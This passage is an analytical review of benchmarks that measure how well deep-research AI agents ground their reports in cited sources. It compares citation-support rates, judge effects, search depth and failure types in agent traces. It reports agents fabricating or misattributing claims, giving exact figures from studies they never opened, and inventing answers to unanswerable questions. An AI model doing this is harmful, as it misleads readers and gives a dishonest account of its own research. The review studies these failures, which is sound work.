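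Citation counts are at best a rough guide to reliability, because a discredited paper may have thousands of citations and a careful paper published last month may have none. They also have no obvious equivalent for a council's budget paper or a news article.

*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests the content of a report against articles by human experts. The researchers turned the articles into 9,430 yes-or-no criteria for 132 tasks, with more than 400 hours of expert review. The criteria cover information, analysis and presentation, and an LLM judge decides whether the report meets each one. According to Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, a system must find the information without consulting the article its task came from.

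This comes closer to testing whether a report is correct and complete than whether it is grounded. Suppose an expert's article on Port Ellery says waits fell on two routes. A report that says the same could meet the criterion without citing anything, while one that accurately cites a mistaken source could fail. The benchmark can therefore reveal errors that FACT misses, but it doesn't show whether a reader could verify the report from its links.

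### Checking the report or checking each agent

All the methods so far start from the finished report. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) argues that this doesn't adequately measure how well a system searches and reasons. These methods also don't show developers which agent to fix.

Hirsch and colleagues instead compare an agent's output with the input it received, treating that input as correct. Each agent has to preserve the input's meaning and carry over its citations. This comparison usually involves much less text than checking a report against hundreds of full pages.

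The two kinds of check can give different results. Suppose a searcher writes in a note that waits fell across Port Ellery, and the writer repeats this in sentence 7 with the note's citation. Sentence 7 fails the check against the page, but only the searcher fails the check against its own input, because the writer repeated the note accurately. The searcher may also make mistakes in notes that the writer never uses, which count against the searcher but don't harm the report.

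A writer could also add a detail that is missing from its notes but happens to be on the cited page. The sentence is then grounded, even though the writer guessed. A developer should still want to know, because the next guess may be wrong.

Checking each agent separately could also miss gradual changes. In the earlier Port Ellery example, each agent changed the claim only slightly, so a lenient judge might accept every step. The same judge would probably reject the resulting sentence when comparing it directly with the page. Developers therefore need both checks, because checking the report shows whether readers receive unsupported claims, and checking each agent helps find where those claims came from.

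### From a claim to a reliable source

A full audit would identify every factual claim, including the uncited ones, find its source, and check that the source supports it. It would also assess the source's reliability and trace the claim through the agents that rewrote it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Autonomous Research Agents* that AI research systems now produce claims that outsiders often lack the means to verify. A stronger conclusion would be that no benchmark audits every step from a claim to the reliability of its source.

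| Method | Uncited claims | Support from the cited source | Quality of the source | Agents' intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACT | Ignored | Checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Onweller and colleagues | Checked if a later citation in the passage covers them | Checked | Relevance only | Not checked |
| DeepScholar-Bench | Count as failures unless a nearby source or the abstract supports them | Checked | Relevance and citation counts | Not checked |
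| DEER | Checked if they rely on an earlier citation | Checked | Reliability and diversity scored | Not checked |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Included if they need a citation | Checked through each agent's input | Not checked | Checked |

DEER checks many uncited claims against sources and scores the reliability of a report's references. *DR. BENCH* (2025) also addresses source quality, by supplying trustworthy sources for its 214 tasks. If grounding consists only of a claim, its citation and the reliability of the cited source, DEER covers all three for the claims it can trace.

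DEER still leaves out claims it can't find a source for, and it doesn't examine the agents' notes. It also combines its measures into overall scores for a report. A report could have many well-supported claims and many reliable references even though its most important claim rests on an unreliable page. To detect this, a benchmark would have to report, for each claim, both whether the source supports it and whether the source is reliable.

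Following claims through the agents also requires a trace, which many developers don't publish. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 per cent had public code, but only 38 per cent had released the traces or random seeds needed to reproduce a run. Most of these systems carry out scientific research, and some run experiments, so the figures may differ for web-based report writers. When a developer releases neither the trace nor a way to recreate it, outsiders can check only the finished report and the pages it cites.

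## How often do cited sources support the report, and does more searching help?

In May 2026, Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC checked on a large scale whether the pages linked in finished reports supported the sentences that cited them. The links nearly always worked, but the pages often didn't support the facts.

### Fourteen models and three tests

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 language models on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. Each model worked as a single agent with web search, and its instructions set a citation format and a minimum amount of searching. A program and an LLM judge then checked whether each citation's link worked and whether the source was relevant and supported the claim. The table shows ten of the models.

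| Model | Questions that led to a cited report | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
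| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Twelve of the 14 models scored above 94 per cent on links. The 11 closed models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all scored above 80 per cent on relevance but only 39 to 77 per cent on facts. A reader who clicks on a link will therefore usually find a page on the right subject, but that page may not support the claim.

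Newer models did not always score higher on facts. Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points lower than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.2. The three open models often failed to produce a cited report. One of them, Pixtral Large, produced one for only 17 per cent of questions, so its factual score of 51 per cent may rest on a few dozen citations.

The comparison may also include reports for only some of the 130 questions. Haiku 4.5's success rate of 83.3 per cent is impossible with 130 questions, because 108 successes would give 83.1 per cent and 109 would give 83.8. All 14 success rates are possible with 30 questions per model, or a multiple of 30. At least some models still had many citations. The program tested 2,159 links for GPT-5.4, and only one failed.

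Onweller and colleagues suggest that models trade off the number of citations against accuracy, since OpenAI's models cited the most and did worse on facts than Anthropic's best. A comparison of three companies can't establish this, because their models differ in many other ways. But citing more doesn't guarantee better citations, and Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that it doesn't guarantee working links either.

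### DRACO's expert criteria

*DRACO* (2026) is a benchmark from Perplexity, which sells a research agent. It contains 100 tasks adapted from real requests to that agent, mostly ones whose answers had disappointed the user. Each task has about 39 criteria, which experts wrote with help from a language model. About half of these cover facts that the report should state correctly, and about five cover citations. An LLM judge decides whether the report meets each criterion.

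The table shows some of the results, along with the amount of text each system took in.

| System | Factual accuracy | Citation quality | Presentation | Input tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research with Opus 4.6 | 67.9% | 64.6% | 90.3% | 779,000 |
| Opus 4.6 with search | 57.9% | 56.2% | 73.8% | 691,000 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 54.9% | 51.5% | 87.1% | 316,000 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 51.4% | 45.8% | 63.2% | 45,000 |
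| Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7% | 42.1% | 65.4% | 669,000 |

Every system scored highest on presentation, so its reports looked better than their facts and citations were.

The citation score is not the share of citations that hold up. Each criterion *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, which is negative for faults, and *mᵢ* is 1 if the report meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

score = Σᵢ *wᵢmᵢ* / Σᵢ max(0, *wᵢ*)

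with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100 per cent. Suppose a task on Port Ellery gives 10 points for citing the town's budget paper, 10 for citing the transport office's review, and −10 for making an unsupported claim. A report that does all three scores 10/20, or 50 per cent, whether it has three citations or three hundred. Weighting matters too. The best system's citation score of 64.6 per cent becomes 75.1 per cent if every criterion counts equally.

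The choice of judge affects the scores even more. The best system scored 70.5 per cent overall with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 75.5 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4 per cent with GPT-5.2. The three judges ranked the systems in much the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

This makes later scores hard to interpret. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026) leaderboard listed Claude Mythos 5 first in June 2026, with 86.4 per cent overall. Anthropic ran that test itself, with Opus 4.6 as judge. Under the same judge, Opus 4.7 scored 77.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent, so Anthropic's models seem to have improved. But Opus 4.8 scored only 58.8 per cent in another company's test with a Gemini model as judge. The leaderboard doesn't score citations separately, so the improvement could be mostly in coverage or presentation.

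### FACT scores since 2025

The first FACT results, which Du and colleagues published in June 2025, look much better. Perplexity's research agent had a citation accuracy of 90 per cent, xAI's Grok 84, Google's agent 81 and OpenAI's 78. Ordinary models with a search tool varied more widely, from 39 per cent for one Perplexity model to 94 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A later version of the paper, for a 2026 conference, added more agents. Du and colleagues now reported 83 per cent for Perplexity's agent, 78 for Google's, 75 for OpenAI's and 53 for Doubao's. LangChain's Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, had only 33 per cent, although its reports had the highest RACE score of the five.

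The LangChain result is the most relevant here because the system's supervisor-and-searcher design is public. A judge can prefer such a system's reports even when most of their citations fail the check. This doesn't establish that the design is at fault, since the same system did much better in Chen and colleagues' study of revision, even with smaller models, though that study used different questions and checks.

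FACT scores from before and after May 2026 are not directly comparable. Google had announced that it would retire the Gemini model that produced the RACE scores, so Du and colleagues changed the judge to GPT-5.5 for RACE and GPT-5.4 mini for FACT. They keep the old and new results on separate leaderboards. Before the change, they compared three possible judges with human ratings of whole reports. That comparison tests the judges for RACE, but a model that rates whole reports well may still be poor at checking citations.

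### Why the figures differ so much

OpenAI's agent scored 78 per cent on FACT in 2025, and GPT-5.4 scored 48 per cent in a 2026 evaluation by Onweller and colleagues. The two methods count different things, although some of the questions came from the same benchmark, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI's models had become much worse at citing.

FACT counts cited statements, while Onweller and colleagues' program also checks each link against the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a report has ten links, and eight of the linked pages support the sentences that cite them. If no uncited sentences come before the links, the program's score is 80 per cent. If two uncited sentences of background or inference come before each link, and the pages support only four of these 20 sentences, the program counts 30 pairs, of which 12 pass. The score falls to 40 per cent, although the agent has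 used its cited pages equally well in both cases.

Whether this is unfair depends on what readers assume. A link at the end of a paragraph often seems to cover the whole paragraph, and in that case the lower score is the better description. But when a sentence states the agent's own conclusion, there may be no page that could support it.

Judges also differ when they apply the same rules. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges applying the PwC method to a report with deliberate errors. Their agreement with human-reviewed labels on factual support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges with similar overall accuracy still differed in leniency, which is enough to raise or lower a published rate.

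Some measures also count claims without citations. *DREAM* (2026) gave three open-source systems, including LangChain's, very low scores for citation integrity. The agent Smolagents, running on Opus 4.6, scored 4.8 out of 100, mainly because it rarely attached claims to particular sources. Opus 4.6 scored 54 per cent on facts in the PwC test, where the instructions required citations and the score excluded questions that produced none.

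Venkit (2026), in *DeepTRACE*, reports citation accuracies of 40 to 80 per cent across systems, between the extremes. The table compares these results.

| Test | What the score counts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, June 2025 | Statements that the linked page supports | 78–90% for four research agents |
| Du and colleagues, later version | The same | 33–83% for five research agents |
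| Venkit | Accuracy of citations | 40–80% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentences that the next link in the passage supports | 24–77% for 14 models |
| *DRACO* | Experts' weighted criteria for citations | 42–65% for seven systems |
| *DREAM* | Integrity of citations, with low scores for rarely citing | 1 and 5 out of 100 for two of three systems |

The tests differ in more than strictness, because they disagree on which model is better. Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 23 points on the facts behind its citations in the PwC test, but Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by 14 points on citation quality in *DRACO*. Opus 4.6 may find more of the sources that experts expect but be less careful about what it attributes to each. This is only a guess, since the systems also had different instructions and tools.

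These results don't give a single rate for how often cited sources support a report. The PwC figures are probably the most useful to a reader, because they come from opening the links and counting each one as covering the text before it. They suggest that in early 2026 a typical strong model failed this check for 40 to 50 per cent of its sentence–link pairs. The failure rate would probably be lower for sentences that directly carry a link.

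### Newer models

Models released later in 2026 have been good at citing real sources but worse at reporting what those sources contain. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven research agents on a narrow task, finding papers on how proteins bind calcium and extracting the measurements. Agents running on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro invented no references. But the best of the seven, Opus 4.8, extracted only 40 per cent of the data correctly when checked against a table that experts had compiled.

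That figure measures correctness against the experts' table, so an agent could lose points for papers it never found, and finding papers was a large part of the problem. Across runs, Opus 4.8 recovered 37 to 74 per cent of the experts' references, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 5 to 37 per cent, so one good report from either agent would be poor evidence of what its next report will contain.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examines a subtler error, which is overstating how closely a real, on-topic paper matches the question. The models had to say whether earlier papers had already answered a research question. Three recent models, Astra, Luna and Sonnet, described 18 to 24 per cent of the partly relevant papers as near matches. These papers were like the Port Ellery review that covers only two routes. Most of the overstatements came in answers that also said the question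 was still open, so an answer could be right overall and still misdescribe a paper it cited.

In one comparison, Astra described 8 per cent of the questions as open when it searched for itself, and 30 per cent when it was given the papers it had found and did not search again. The sources were the same, so something about the search seems to have made Astra more likely to conclude that earlier work had covered the question. Perhaps the other search results in its context made earlier work seem more complete than it was.

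### From 2 tool calls to 150

Onweller and colleagues directly tested the effect of more searching by running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with seven different limits on the number of tool calls. The table shows how often the cited pages supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
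| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 per cent throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that more retrieval overloads the models, which still choose suitable pages but get more facts wrong.

The reported decline of about 42 per cent is the mean of two drops in percentage points, 61.9 for GPT-5.4 and 22.1 for Opus 4.6. These drops are too different for one figure to describe both models well. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 lost 79 per cent and Opus 4.6 lost 28 per cent.

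The decline wasn't steady either. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150. Opus 4.6 hardly changed after 50 calls. If overload were the whole explanation, GPT-5.4 would have to be overloaded by ten calls, which is few for these agents.

### How firm is the result?

Onweller and colleagues don't say how many citations each percentage is based on. If each is a simple share of the citations, we can work out the smallest possible number from the decimals. At two calls, GPT-5.4's 78.6 per cent requires at least 14 citations (11 out of 14), and Opus 4.6's 80.0 per cent requires at least 5 (4 out of 5). At 150 calls, Opus 4.6's 57.9 per cent requires at least 19 (11 out of 19). The true totals may be several times larger, but if they are this small, chance could easily account for the whole difference between Opus 4.6's scores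 at two and 150 calls.

GPT-5.4's later fall from 46 to 17 per cent is harder to attribute to chance. If the judge scored relevance and facts for the same citations, the percentages for relevance and facts together imply at least 98 citations at 10 calls and at least 120 at 150 calls. The fall is too large to be chance if those citations were independent. They may not have been, since one bad report can contain dozens of citations with the same fault. The number of reports at each number of calls is also unknown.

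The fact score could also depend on how much of each page the judge read. The relevance judge read 5,000 characters, less than two printed pages. Onweller and colleagues state no limit for the fact judge. If it had the same limit, it would have rejected a correct figure that appeared late in a long government report. An agent that makes more tool calls is more likely to open long documents and use such details, so its fact score could fall even if it copied every figure accurately. Its relevance score would stay high, because the opening of a document usually shows its subject.

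Longer searches may also change how agents write. An agent that makes two tool calls has little material and may list a few facts, each with a link, while one that makes a hundred may write paragraphs that combine findings and put one link at the end. Because that link counts for the whole paragraph, longer passages would lower the score. Onweller and colleagues could test this by reporting the number of sentences per link for each number of tool calls, or by scoring only the sentences that carry a link.

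The main experiment's results also fit poorly with those of the depth experiment. In the main experiment, closed models made 73 to 211 tool calls and open models made 7 to 60. If those figures are averages per report, the depth experiment suggests GPT-5.4 should have scored about 17 to 37 per cent, but it scored 47.7. If they are totals over many reports, most reports involved only a few calls. Opus 4.6's score of 54.2 per cent in the main experiment is more consistent with long searches. The depth experiment also set only a maximum number of calls, which an agent need not reach, so the actual amount of searching may have differed less than the limits did.

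The two-call reports probably also contained fewer and easier claims. A very short report is not much use to someone who needs a thorough one, even if a high share of its sentences are supported. The experiment is good evidence that long runs of GPT-5.4 produced reports that failed this check unusually often, but weak evidence that more searching makes models in general misrepresent their sources.

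### Do agents that search more write better reports?

*LifeSearch* (2026) appears to support the opposite conclusion. It scores reports on everyday and professional questions for correctness, completeness and supporting evidence. Across 12 systems, those that took more steps tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.76. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps and scored 63 per cent, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and scored 37 per cent.

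Stronger models may search longer and also write better, so this doesn't show that extra steps would help any particular model. *LifeSearch* also gives a report a higher score for covering more of the expected material. An agent could score higher this way while a smaller share of its sentences is supported, as seems to have happened when GPT-5.4 had more tool calls.

The amount of text an agent takes in is, by itself, a poor predictor of how well its report scores on facts and citations. On *DRACO*, Opus 4.5 used 15 times as many input tokens as OpenAI's agent but scored lower on both. Opus 4.6 used about as many as Opus 4.5 and scored much higher on both. Companies may count these tokens differently, but that can't explain the gap between the two Claude models, which had the same tools.

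### Separate contexts

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each kept their research in a single agent's context. A supervisor could instead divide 150 tool calls among ten searchers, each with 15 calls and its own context window. If the overload explanation is right, this should help, because each searcher would work in the range where about 45 per cent of GPT-5.4's citations pass, instead of 17 per cent. But 45 per cent is still poor, and the writer would have to combine ten notes without adding mistakes.

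In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a model small enough to run on a laptop write cited answers to 63 research questions, using a fixed collection of 1,062 documents. Chaganti varied how much of each source the model saw, and whether the sources came from a search engine or were the papers that human authors had cited on the same question.

| Characters shown per source | Claims supported, sources from search | Claims supported, authors' own sources |
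|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44.6% | 36.7% |
| 800 | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| 1,200 | 57.2% | 52.4% |
| 1,500 | 58.1% | 58.0% |

Showing the model more of each source raised the share of supported claims, and the first increases in text helped most. Better sources didn't raise that share, however much of each one the model saw, but they did help it cite more of the papers that the human authors had cited. Showing it more text didn't help with this. When it had to rely on search, it cited only about 40 per cent of those papers at every text length.

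These results don't mean that agents should read whole pages, because even 1,500 characters is a short extract and a much larger model may behave differently. Whole documents gave the worst support in the RAGTIME runs, and WebWeaver's writer cited sources better when it had less evidence at once. The results are compatible if a model needs a reasonable amount of text from each source but does worse with too many sources at once.

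A searcher with a narrow task needs only a few pages and has room to read them properly. This benefit may disappear if a page summariser first cuts each page to a few lines, or if the supervisor assigns tasks so broad that the searcher's context fills up anyway.

A separate context also doesn't stop a searcher from confusing the pages within it. In one of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, a searcher wrote that PwC's US firm would invest a billion dollars in AI over three years, or roughly 0.5 per cent of its annual fee income. The cited source did not contain the percentage, which came from other documents the searcher had read but not cited, including a LinkedIn post.

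LangChain's 33 per cent on FACT is another reason for caution, because its searchers do have separate contexts. A fair test would give one agent and a team of searchers the same model, questions and total number of tool calls, then check every claim against the full saved pages. None of the experiments above did this, so the PwC results can't show whether a team would have avoided GPT-5.4's decline.

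## At what stage of the research do unsupported claims arise?

A finished report doesn't show how an unsupported sentence got into it. The agent may have misread a page early on, planned its next searches around the mistake, and reported the results faithfully. Or it may have done sound research and then added an unsupported number while writing. Researchers have to read the agent's trace to tell which happened.

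### Four kinds of failure

Zhan, Fan and colleagues introduced DeepHalluBench, a test that examines an agent's whole run, in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026). They treat research as a loop of planning, searching and summarising, with the report as the last summary, and sort failures into four types.

A grounding failure is a claim that the sources don't support, whether it is fabricated or misattributed. For example, a page announces a new product, but the agent writes that the launch raised quarterly revenue by 15 per cent.

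In a noise-induced failure, the agent retrieves relevant evidence but doesn't use it. For example, an agent might retrieve the review saying that Port Ellery's bus trial was limited to two routes, but write its summary from three news stories that leave this out.

An intent failure is a plan that misses part of the request. For example, a user asks for full-time jobs and the agent searches for jobs of any kind. Occasionally an agent searches for something completely off topic, such as medieval banking rules when the question is about the 2008 financial crisis.

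A propagation failure is a step built on an earlier false claim. If the agent wrongly concludes that waits fell across Port Ellery, it might next search for how the town paid for extra buses on all fourteen routes. That search would make sense if the conclusion were true.

Only grounding failures are themselves unsupported claims. A report can ignore good evidence or half of the request and still have a source for every sentence. But the other failures can each lead to unsupported claims by leaving the writer with a gap to fill or a false premise to work from.

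### Finding the failures in a trace

Commercial research agents usually show their progress on a web page but don't give outsiders a structured log. Zhan and colleagues wrote software that turns these pages back into a sequence of plans, searches and summaries. A language model then splits the request into conditions, the plans into single actions, and the summaries and report into single claims. The model leaves out speculative claims, such as those containing "likely" or "may".

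The program checks claims in the report against the cited documents, and claims made during the research against everything the agent retrieved. It cuts the documents into passages of 15 sentences and selects up to five that best match the claim. A small model, trained to tell whether one text implies another, accepts the claim if its confidence is above 99 per cent. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judges the remaining claims.

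If a cited claim fails, the program searches the other retrieved documents to tell whether the claim is a misattribution or a fabrication. The program also gives a claim from the middle of the research a second check, because it may be a reasonable inference from earlier findings.

Another check compares each planned action with the request and with earlier actions and findings. The program also records any conditions in the request that no action addressed.

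Measuring unused evidence is less direct. The program groups passages with similar content and ranks the groups by relevance to the request. A group counts as used if any passage in it supported a claim. Each unused group *c* adds a penalty of

*P*꜀ = *S*꜀ × *N*꜀ / *R*꜀

where *S*꜀ is the number of passages in the group, *R*꜀ is its rank, with 1 the most relevant, and *N*꜀ is the number of lower-ranked groups that the agent did use. If an agent ignored a group of four passages ranked second but used six less relevant groups, the penalty would be 4 × 6 / 2 = 12. The program divides the total by an estimate of the worst possible total. The result runs from 0 to 1, but it isn't the share of evidence that the agent ignored.

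To validate the claim checker, Zhan and colleagues ran it on two sets of claims that people had already labelled. It was right on 95.2 per cent of claims about Wikipedia articles and 87.3 per cent of scientific claims. For the other parts of the evaluator, two annotators reviewed 20 runs containing about 8,800 claims and actions. Their agreement before discussion was 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

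The team used these labels to correct the evaluator's prompts over three rounds, and the share of items with a discrepancy fell from 71 to 46 to 4 per cent. The team seems to have used the same 20 runs each time, so the share would probably be higher than 4 per cent on new runs.

### Results for six systems

The table gives the results for five commercial research agents and Salesforce's open-source system. Unused evidence is a score out of 100, and the other columns are percentages. Grok doesn't show its plans, so its last three cells are empty.

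| System | Claims fabricated | Claims misattributed | Unused evidence | Actions off the request | Conditions neglected | Actions built on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 28 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 31 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 39 | 3.1 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 24 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 48 | – | – | – |
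| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 10 | 2.2 | 28.5 | 0.9 |

Fabrications and misattributions together make up 22 to 23 per cent of claims for Gemini, OpenAI, Perplexity and Qwen, so these systems differ more in the kind of error than in the total. OpenAI's agent fabricated more than the other three but was better at citing the right document.

Salesforce's system, in which a planner divides the work among four search agents, had by far the most misattributions. This would be expected if citations get mixed up when text passes between agents, but one system is not enough evidence to establish that they do.

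These error rates don't represent everyday use, because Zhan and colleagues chose questions to provoke errors. They ran two open-source agents on 322 candidate questions and kept the 75 with the worst results, 25 from each of three collections. They then added 25 unanswerable questions, each made by changing a detail in an answerable one. In one, for instance, they changed a footballer's star sign from Taurus to Scorpio.

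Half of the 100 questions ask for a short answer instead of a report. Fabrication was more common in the short answers, while misattribution was more common in the long reports, which have many more citations.

The rebuilt traces add some uncertainty, because a claim with a good source can look like a fabrication if the company's web page doesn't list everything its agent read. The checker also failed to recognise support for about 5 per cent of the supported Wikipedia claims. Similar mistakes could account for a good part of a 10 per cent fabrication rate, although the second check should catch some of them. Other choices lower the rates, since the judge resolves unclear cases in the claim's favour and speculative claims don't count.

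### Do early errors cause the later ones?

Zhan and colleagues also traced how errors spread. They linked each false claim to any later false claim it implied and to any planned action that relied on it. They could do this only for Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce, because the other systems show too little of their intermediate work. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57 per cent of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. Salesforce's system had fewer such errors early on, and more than 40 per cent of its errors came in the last third.

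The 57 per cent figure looks like a strong argument for catching mistakes early, but it is close to what chance would produce. Suppose two errors fall at random points in a run, and the later one follows from the earlier one. The earlier error falls in the first third unless both fall in the remaining two-thirds, so the probability is

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

If one error leads to two others, the same reasoning gives 70 per cent. Early errors can affect more later steps, and the result doesn't show that they are otherwise more harmful than late ones. A better test would compare the share of early errors that led to others with the same share for errors from the middle of the run.

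It is also unclear how many unsupported claims result from earlier ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of planned actions were based on a false claim, but that figure excludes false claims that pass directly from one summary to the next.

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had human experts label the errors in another collection of traces. The collection covers 2,790 runs on questions with short answers, using two agent frameworks and three models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They divided each run into stretches with a single aim, such as finding a document or checking a date. Language models proposed possible errors, and the experts checked them against the trace. A stretch counted as an error if the agent introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected its answer.

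About 68 per cent of the runs contained at least one error. Agents spent much of their time searching, but the error rate was far higher when they made a decision or settled on a final answer. This is partly because the experts didn't count failed searches or tentative guesses as errors. Still, it suggests that errors often occur when an agent starts treating a guess as a fact. For example, an agent looking for the footballer might find a player who fits three of five conditions, and then search only for details of his career.

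Failed runs had many more first errors at the very beginning and at the very end than successful runs did. This suggests that the later steps also matter, rather than nearly everything depending on the early ones.

Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, 37 per cent contained an error. Missing evidence was the most common fault, but it led to a wrong answer less often than some rarer faults, such as skipping a check. That lower rate is less reassuring for a research report than for a quiz question, because a true sentence with no evidence behind it is still ungrounded.

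Tracing a failure back to its origin is hard to automate. Wang and colleagues gave language models 1,000 of these runs and asked them to find the errors. With the best method, which tracks each claim, its evidence and the later steps that depend on it, the models identified the first error in only 24.1 per cent of runs. Without it, they did so in 10 to 16 per cent.

Zhan and colleagues used a language model for a similar task, identifying the error that caused each wrong short answer. For most systems, the model usually picked a fabrication in a summary written during the research. It had a list of detected errors to guide it, but its choices are probably still quite unreliable.

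Some unsupported answers seem to arise only at the last step. When the evaluator had found no earlier error, Salesforce's agent tended to respond that it couldn't find an answer, while the commercial agents often made one up. Gemini identified none of the 25 unanswerable questions, even with two attempts at each, OpenAI's agent identified seven, and Salesforce's identified 20. But Salesforce's agent also failed to answer any of the 25 answerable questions, so its tendency to decline may not be much use in practice.

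### Does a false claim grow or fade along a chain?

A later agent might correct a false claim instead of building on it. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had up to three models answer the same question in turn, on subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire, with each model able to read the earlier answers. In chains of three, a score for unsupported or false content fell from 0.42 in the first answer to 0.27 in the last. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, apparently in part because the later models removed or spoiled some correct claims.

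The averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in these chains and Llama 3 70B always went last, so the improvement may largely reflect a difference between the models. In a further test that varied the order, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last and 0.42 when it went first, so seeing other answers does seem to have helped it.

This is modest evidence that errors can decrease when a second model reviews an answer. But the models in the test didn't search, and each received the original question and every earlier answer in full. In a research system, the model that writes the report often has only condensed notes.

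### Evidence that arrives late or appears only once

An agent may find a page that would correct a false claim only after it has accepted the claim. Zhan and colleagues found that agents used far fewer passages from later searches, even when those searches returned more relevant documents. They compare this to anchoring, people's tendency to give too much weight to what they learn first. In the Port Ellery case, the agent might read the news stories first and then make little use of the review that mentions the two routes.

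Some of the decline may be sensible, because an agent often searches again to confirm something and has little need to use both pages if they agree.

Zhan and colleagues think the pattern comes from how the systems are organised, because it hardly changed when they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's system. The figure for early use of evidence was 39 per cent with both models. If this is the share of used evidence that came from the first third of the run, the preference for early evidence was mild, since drawing equally on each third would give 33 per cent. The comparison also covered only 20 questions and two models from one company.

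Agents also seemed to neglect evidence that appeared in only one or a few passages. In the most relevant quarter of passage groups, agents left 84 per cent of small groups unused, compared with 74 per cent of large ones. All six systems left a larger share of small groups unused. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents prefer information that is often repeated.

The counting rule could produce this result without any such preference. A group counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, so a larger group is more likely to count as used. An agent that chose passages at random, using each with a probability of 20 per cent, would leave 80 per cent of single-passage groups unused but only 41 per cent (0.8⁴) of four-passage groups. Researchers would need to correct for this before concluding that agents undervalue rare evidence.

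The concern is still reasonable, because a qualification such as "on two routes" may appear only in the original document, while dozens of other pages repeat the headline figure without it.

### Drifting from the request

Yu and colleagues looked for failures in 100 runs of LangChain's Open Deep Research (using GPT-5) and 100 runs of Step-DeepResearch (using Step-3.5-Flash) on the tasks in DeepResearch Bench. GPT-5 read the traces and judged whether each run had any of three faults. A run could have more than one.

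| Finding | Open Deep Research | Step-DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted from the request | 51 | 7 |
| Unsupported synthesis | 25 | 80 |
| Ignored conflicting evidence or relied too much on one source | 10 | 23 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

Unsupported synthesis means the report contains claims the retrieved evidence doesn't back up. In one case, a user wanted evidence on whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year could have a measurable effect on its region. The agent failed to open several of the studies it cited but still gave exact figures for them, including 18,377 jobs for one airport. It also gave another airport's direct spending as $153 million, without mentioning that a search result had put it at $295 million. The agent could have reported that it hadn't been able to read the studies, so this error arose in the writing, after a failure in the search.

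The two systems differ in framework and model, so the results don't show whether LangChain's design causes drift or Step-DeepResearch's design encourages invention. GPT-5 was also judging reports that GPT-5 had written, and may have scored them too leniently. The systems scored much closer on FACT, at 47 and 41 per cent. The measures count different things, since a single bad passage marks a whole report as having unsupported synthesis, but a gap of 25 to 80 is still worth checking with a different judge.

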